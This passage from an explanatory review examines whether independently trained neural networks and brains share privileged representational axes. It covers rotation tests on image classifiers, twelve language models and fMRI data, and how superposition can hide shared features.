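They used soft matching for deeper layers, where filters are harder to interpret. The match between two copies of the classifier ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, declined steadily in both early and late layers as they rotated one copy. It also declined when they compared ResNet20 with a different architecture, VGG16, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks' axes were therefore similar, though far from identical.

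Earlier work emphasised the differences between networks. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) reports that Li, Yosinski and colleagues found groups of neurons in separately trained image networks that spanned the same low-dimensional spaces, although the individual neurons differed. It also describes a 2024 study of five GPT-2 models in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons counted as universal. These findings are compatible with Khosla and Williams's, because a threshold for universality counts only neurons with very close counterparts, while a rotation test can detect a weak tendency to share axes across the whole layer.

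Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to several kinds of brain recording and covered both vision and hearing. They found consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

Parts of the visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places or food, perhaps because these categories matter for survival. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that artificial networks, which have no need to survive, also contain neurons selective for particular classes. Khosla and colleagues instead found computational advantages in the shared axes, which required fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and generalised better under biologically realistic constraints. This fits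 the earlier theory that penalising activity favours one factor per neuron, although most artificial networks are trained without such a penalty.

Functional MRI (fMRI) records from voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Neurons with similar responses often lie close together, so a voxel can be selective because of how the brain arranges its cells. Two people could then have matching voxels even if their individual neurons didn't match, and telling the difference would require recordings from single cells.

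Matching can still reveal differences that other measures miss. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings from four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 images. Linear regression, which can mix a model's units freely, gave similar scores to every model and every part of the visual system. Soft matching gave higher scores to convolutional networks than to transformers, and to the visual pathway that neuroscientists associate with recognising objects than to two other pathways.

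### A basis can matter without being unique

Independently trained networks could learn different neurons because they are too narrow. With infinitely many neurons, the random starting weights would contain every possible neuron in fixed proportions, so two networks would start the same and should learn the same neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether real networks approach this limit. They trained pairs of ResNet20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, at up to 32 times the original width, and matched the neurons in each pair one to one. The average correlation between matched neurons barely changed with width and stayed well below 1.

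This contradicted a common interpretation of another experiment, that wide networks learn nearly the same neurons. If we reorder one network's neurons to match another's and then average their weights, the averaged network works better when the two networks are wide. In earlier work on wide CIFAR-10 networks, averaging raised the error by less than 2 percentage points. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wide networks than in narrow ones when they skipped the reordering, or when they averaged a trained network with random weights of the same overall size. Wide networks seem to tolerate changes to their weights better, whether or not their neurons match.

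They also found that, at all but the narrowest width, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. They take this as evidence against a shared basis. But if most units in an untrained layer track the overall brightness of the image, they will correlate strongly with each other, and rotating one layer will hardly change those correlations. The comparison therefore needs a control in which one layer is rotated. Without it, the score might fall during training simply because the activations came to vary in more directions.

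Brown and colleagues then tested whether any basis would work equally well. They took a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92 per cent accuracy, randomly rotated the first layer's weighted sums before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining didn't recover the lost accuracy, and the loss grew with depth. The rotated layers did about as badly as layers with random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing only a single layer also reduced accuracy significantly.

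The researchers trained this network with SGD, so Adam's dependence on the axes can't explain the result. A small example shows how a random basis can fail even though several different bases work. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is red or round but not both. The input r is 1 if the object is red and −1 if it isn't, and s is 1 if the object is round and −1 if it isn't. One network uses the neurons ReLU(r − s) and ReLU(s − r), and another uses ReLU(r + s) and ReLU(−r − s).

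| Object | Correct answer | First network | Second network | First network, rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | No | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red only | Yes | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.83, 0) |
| Round only | Yes | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | No | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Both networks solve the task, the first by answering yes when either neuron is active and the second by answering yes when neither is. No neuron in one network correlates positively with any neuron in the other. In the rotated layer, "round only" produces the same activations as "red and round", although the two inputs need opposite answers. Retraining later layers can't fix this, because the ReLU has removed the difference between them.

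If we retrained the rotated layer as well, its weights could undo the rotation. The experiment therefore shows that these particular weights depend on their orientation relative to the ReLU, but not that every good solution uses the same neurons.

The early layers seem to influence which solution a network reaches. Brown and colleagues trained an image classifier, copied its first two blocks into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining blocks from new random weights. The later neurons of the two networks then matched much better than those of networks trained separately from the start. The result held for both a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer.

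Removing the nonlinearity after each residual connection in ResNet20, which leaves an entirely linear path through the network, made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that residual connections, which pass coordinates forward with little change, carried the basis from the early blocks to the later ones. The copied blocks may instead give the later neurons the same inputs. Either way, differences that begin with random starting weights can persist because several sets of neurons can perform the task.

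### Twelve language models

de Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers. The other three are Mamba models, which process text without attention. The researchers chose each unit's best partner on one set of sentences and measured the correlation on another, so partners that matched by luck wouldn't raise the score.

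They first used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with the other models and with a copy of itself trained from another random seed. The average score was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models had the highest score, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about the same amount. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more similar overall without making their axes noticeably more alike.

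The researchers next compared the models with fMRI recordings from people reading the same sentences. They kept the voxels with the most reliable responses in each person's language network, the brain regions that respond to language. For each voxel, they used only the best-matching model unit.

| Brain data | Model's own axes | Random rotation | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
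| 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

Rotation again lowered the score for every model. Noise in the scans accounts for only part of the low correlations. A standard formula based on the voxels' average reliability suggests that a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.5.

To test what units represent, as well as whether they recur, the researchers looked for single units that tracked known properties of words and sentences. One dataset pairs correct and incorrect endings on made-up words. Others contain grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, or phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". The last two contain people's ratings of words for sensory qualities, such as how strongly we experience what the word names by touch, and emotional qualities, such as pleasantness.

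| Property | Advantage of own axes over random rotation | Models with an advantage | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the highest score found by searching over rotations. The best rotation scored much higher than the models' own axes in every model and for every property. de Varda and colleagues conclude that the models' axes are "partially canonical", meaning better than random directions but far from the best available.

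We should expect the best rotation for a property to beat any existing unit, because it can place the most informative direction in the whole space on a single axis. The researchers also tested a single rotation for all the properties, and its scores were within 0.015 of those in the table. However, the datasets contain only 23 labels and ratings in total, and the streams have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A single rotation can therefore put each of the 23 directions close to its own axis, provided they don't overlap too much.

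The models' own axes came closer to the best rotation in the brain comparison. When the researchers included every voxel in the language network, the scores for the longer set of sentences were 0.037 after a random rotation, 0.044 on the models' own axes and 0.057 after the best rotation. The score on the models' own axes was therefore about a third of the way from random to best.

The researchers also trained a linear predictor for each linguistic property on all of a model's units, and used kurtosis to measure how far the predictor's weights were concentrated in a few units. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the model's own axes than after random rotations. Concentrating a property in a few units might keep it from interfering with others, but the researchers didn't test this.

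### When the shared axes appear

If the architecture caused the shared axes, two untrained models should already have them. de Varda and colleagues tested this with five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared models trained from different seeds at 29 points in training. Before training, rotation lowered the score by an average of only 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end, the average drop was 0.014, and it had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens.

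The gap wasn't just a by-product of growing overall similarity. In the four larger model sizes, the unrotated and rotated scores both peaked early, after about a billion tokens, then fell and partly recovered, but the gap between them kept slowly increasing. In the two largest sizes, a measure of similarity that ignores rotation also increased throughout training, even while the matching scores fell.

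The theory that hard tasks force neurons to match doesn't predict a gap in the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearity. The growth during training fits de Varda and colleagues' suggestion that the stream's coordinates get their responses from MLP neurons, but doesn't confirm it, since they didn't trace any matching coordinate back to the neurons that write to it.

### How much can a small gap tell us?

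A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of a unit's variance, and 0.25 to about 6 per cent. The gap is consistent enough that it is probably not due to chance, but the coordinates could still differ from random directions for an uninteresting reason.

The model's own axes could score higher than rotated ones because a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. Suppose a stream has 1,000 coordinates, one with a variance of 1,000 and the others with a variance of 1, and that ordinary features point in random directions among the others. After a random rotation, each coordinate picks up about a thousandth of the large coordinate's variance, which raises its total variance from 1 to about 2. Its correlation with anything unrelated to the large coordinate then falls by a factor of √2, for example from 0.27 to 0.19. The rotated axes would therefore score lower, even though no ordinary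 feature lined up with the original ones.

Language models do have such coordinates, and Adam helps create them. De Varda and colleagues standardised each unit, which prevents this problem only if it is done before the rotation. They also left out the first token, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special marker. In most models, the vectors for these tokens were orders of magnitude longer than the rest and had inflated the results.

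Averaging over the tokens of each sentence may have the opposite effect and hide shared units. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one word in a 20-word sentence and near 0 on the others. Its average is about 0.5, which small fluctuations on the other words could obscure. Averages favour units that respond throughout a sentence, for example to its topic, over units that respond to a single word. They also make it easier to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

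The choice of matching rule had a smaller effect. The researchers counted strong negative correlations as matches, whereas Khosla and colleagues counted only positive ones. Switching to the stricter rule changed only one conclusion, making the brain result for the shorter set of sentences marginal. The researchers traced this change to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all units point the same way along a common direction.

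### Superposition can hide shared features

Two networks can represent the same features and still have poorly matched units, because each network can combine the features differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the effect for uncorrelated features with equal variance. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its partner in the other responds equally to n features including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

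The score can be low even if every neuron in both networks combines the same number of features. Suppose one network pairs its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), while the other pairs them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 1). Every neuron shares one feature with its best match in the other network, so each correlation is 1/2, although both networks represent all six features.

Longon and colleagues tested whether training produces such differences, using pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random seed. Each network compressed 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network scored below 0.5, based on the features that both networks represented. The ReLU makes the neuron axes special within each network, but the axes of one network rarely recur in the other. The toy features were independent, so training had little reason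 to prefer one combination to another. In real data, some features rarely appear together, which could lead different networks to combine the same features.

To keep these arrangements from affecting the comparison, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the learned features instead of the neurons. This greatly raised the score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had kept different features. In pairs of image classifiers, it raised the score in both vision transformer layers they tested. Of the two ResNet50 layers they tested, it raised the score in the deeper one but lowered it in the one from the middle of the network.

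Learned features also improved linear predictions of brain responses, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. An autoencoder with random weights controlled for the larger number of units and their sparsity. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that a trained autoencoder might still construct new features rather than recover the network's own.

Measures that ignore rotation still have the problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analyse two networks that each compress the same n features into m neurons using independent random directions. When the features are uncorrelated, two common measures of geometric similarity, representational similarity analysis and linear centred kernel alignment, both give a score of about m/(m + n).

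For 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is only 0.09, even though the two networks represent the same features. If the features are sparse enough, each network's activations still contain enough information to recover them. The score is low because the angles between feature directions differ between the two networks.

This can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose two other networks each have 500 neurons and also represent 1,000 features, but share only half of them. Under the same assumptions, their score is about 0.5 × 500/1,500, or 0.17, nearly twice that of the pair with identical features. Liu and colleagues confirmed this kind of reversal in simulations.

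Random directions are close to a worst case, because real networks trained on similar data may develop similar angles between their features. Liu and colleagues found that learned features again produced higher scores than the original activations in image and language models. They point out that the standard measures combine which features a network represents with how it encodes them, though this doesn't make the measures wrong.

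Superposition can therefore lower both the score on a model's own axes and the score after rotation, but it can't easily explain the gap between them. If every network oriented its features at random, rotating one network's features would make no difference on average, so a consistent gap requires something else that distinguishes the axes. Longon and colleagues suggest that different networks might combine features in similar ways, in which case polysemantic neurons would also recur across networks.

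### Why vision and language might differ

In the vision and hearing systems that Khosla and colleagues studied, the original axes were much closer to the best rotation than they were in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language models have to use the same activations for word endings, grammar, meaning and reasoning, which makes it harder to give each property its own axis. They note that the brain's language regions also handle word meaning and grammar together.

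But the networks being compared also differ in architecture and in which part was measured. Convolutional networks apply an activation function to individual units in most of their layers, while the language study looked only at residual streams. Image transformers are a better comparison for language models, but Robinson and Bonner found strongly specialised coordinates in only some of them. Comparing MLP neurons with MLP neurons, and residual streams with residual streams, would separate the effect of language from the effect of architecture.

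Few neurons in GPT-2 are universal, which suggests that an elementwise activation function doesn't guarantee close matches between neurons in language models either. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi guarantees close matches only between networks that already agree closely up to an affine map. Superposition and chance could explain many of the remaining differences, since both allow networks to combine the same features in different ways.

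For the residual stream, the gap that develops during training is evidence for the optimiser explanation over architecture alone, although these experiments didn't vary the optimiser. Most of the agreement between language models depends little on either model's axes. Their score is still 0.25 after a random rotation, whereas unrelated models would score close to zero because the researchers tested on sentences they hadn't used for matching. That agreement must come from geometry the models share, as the data-based explanations predict.
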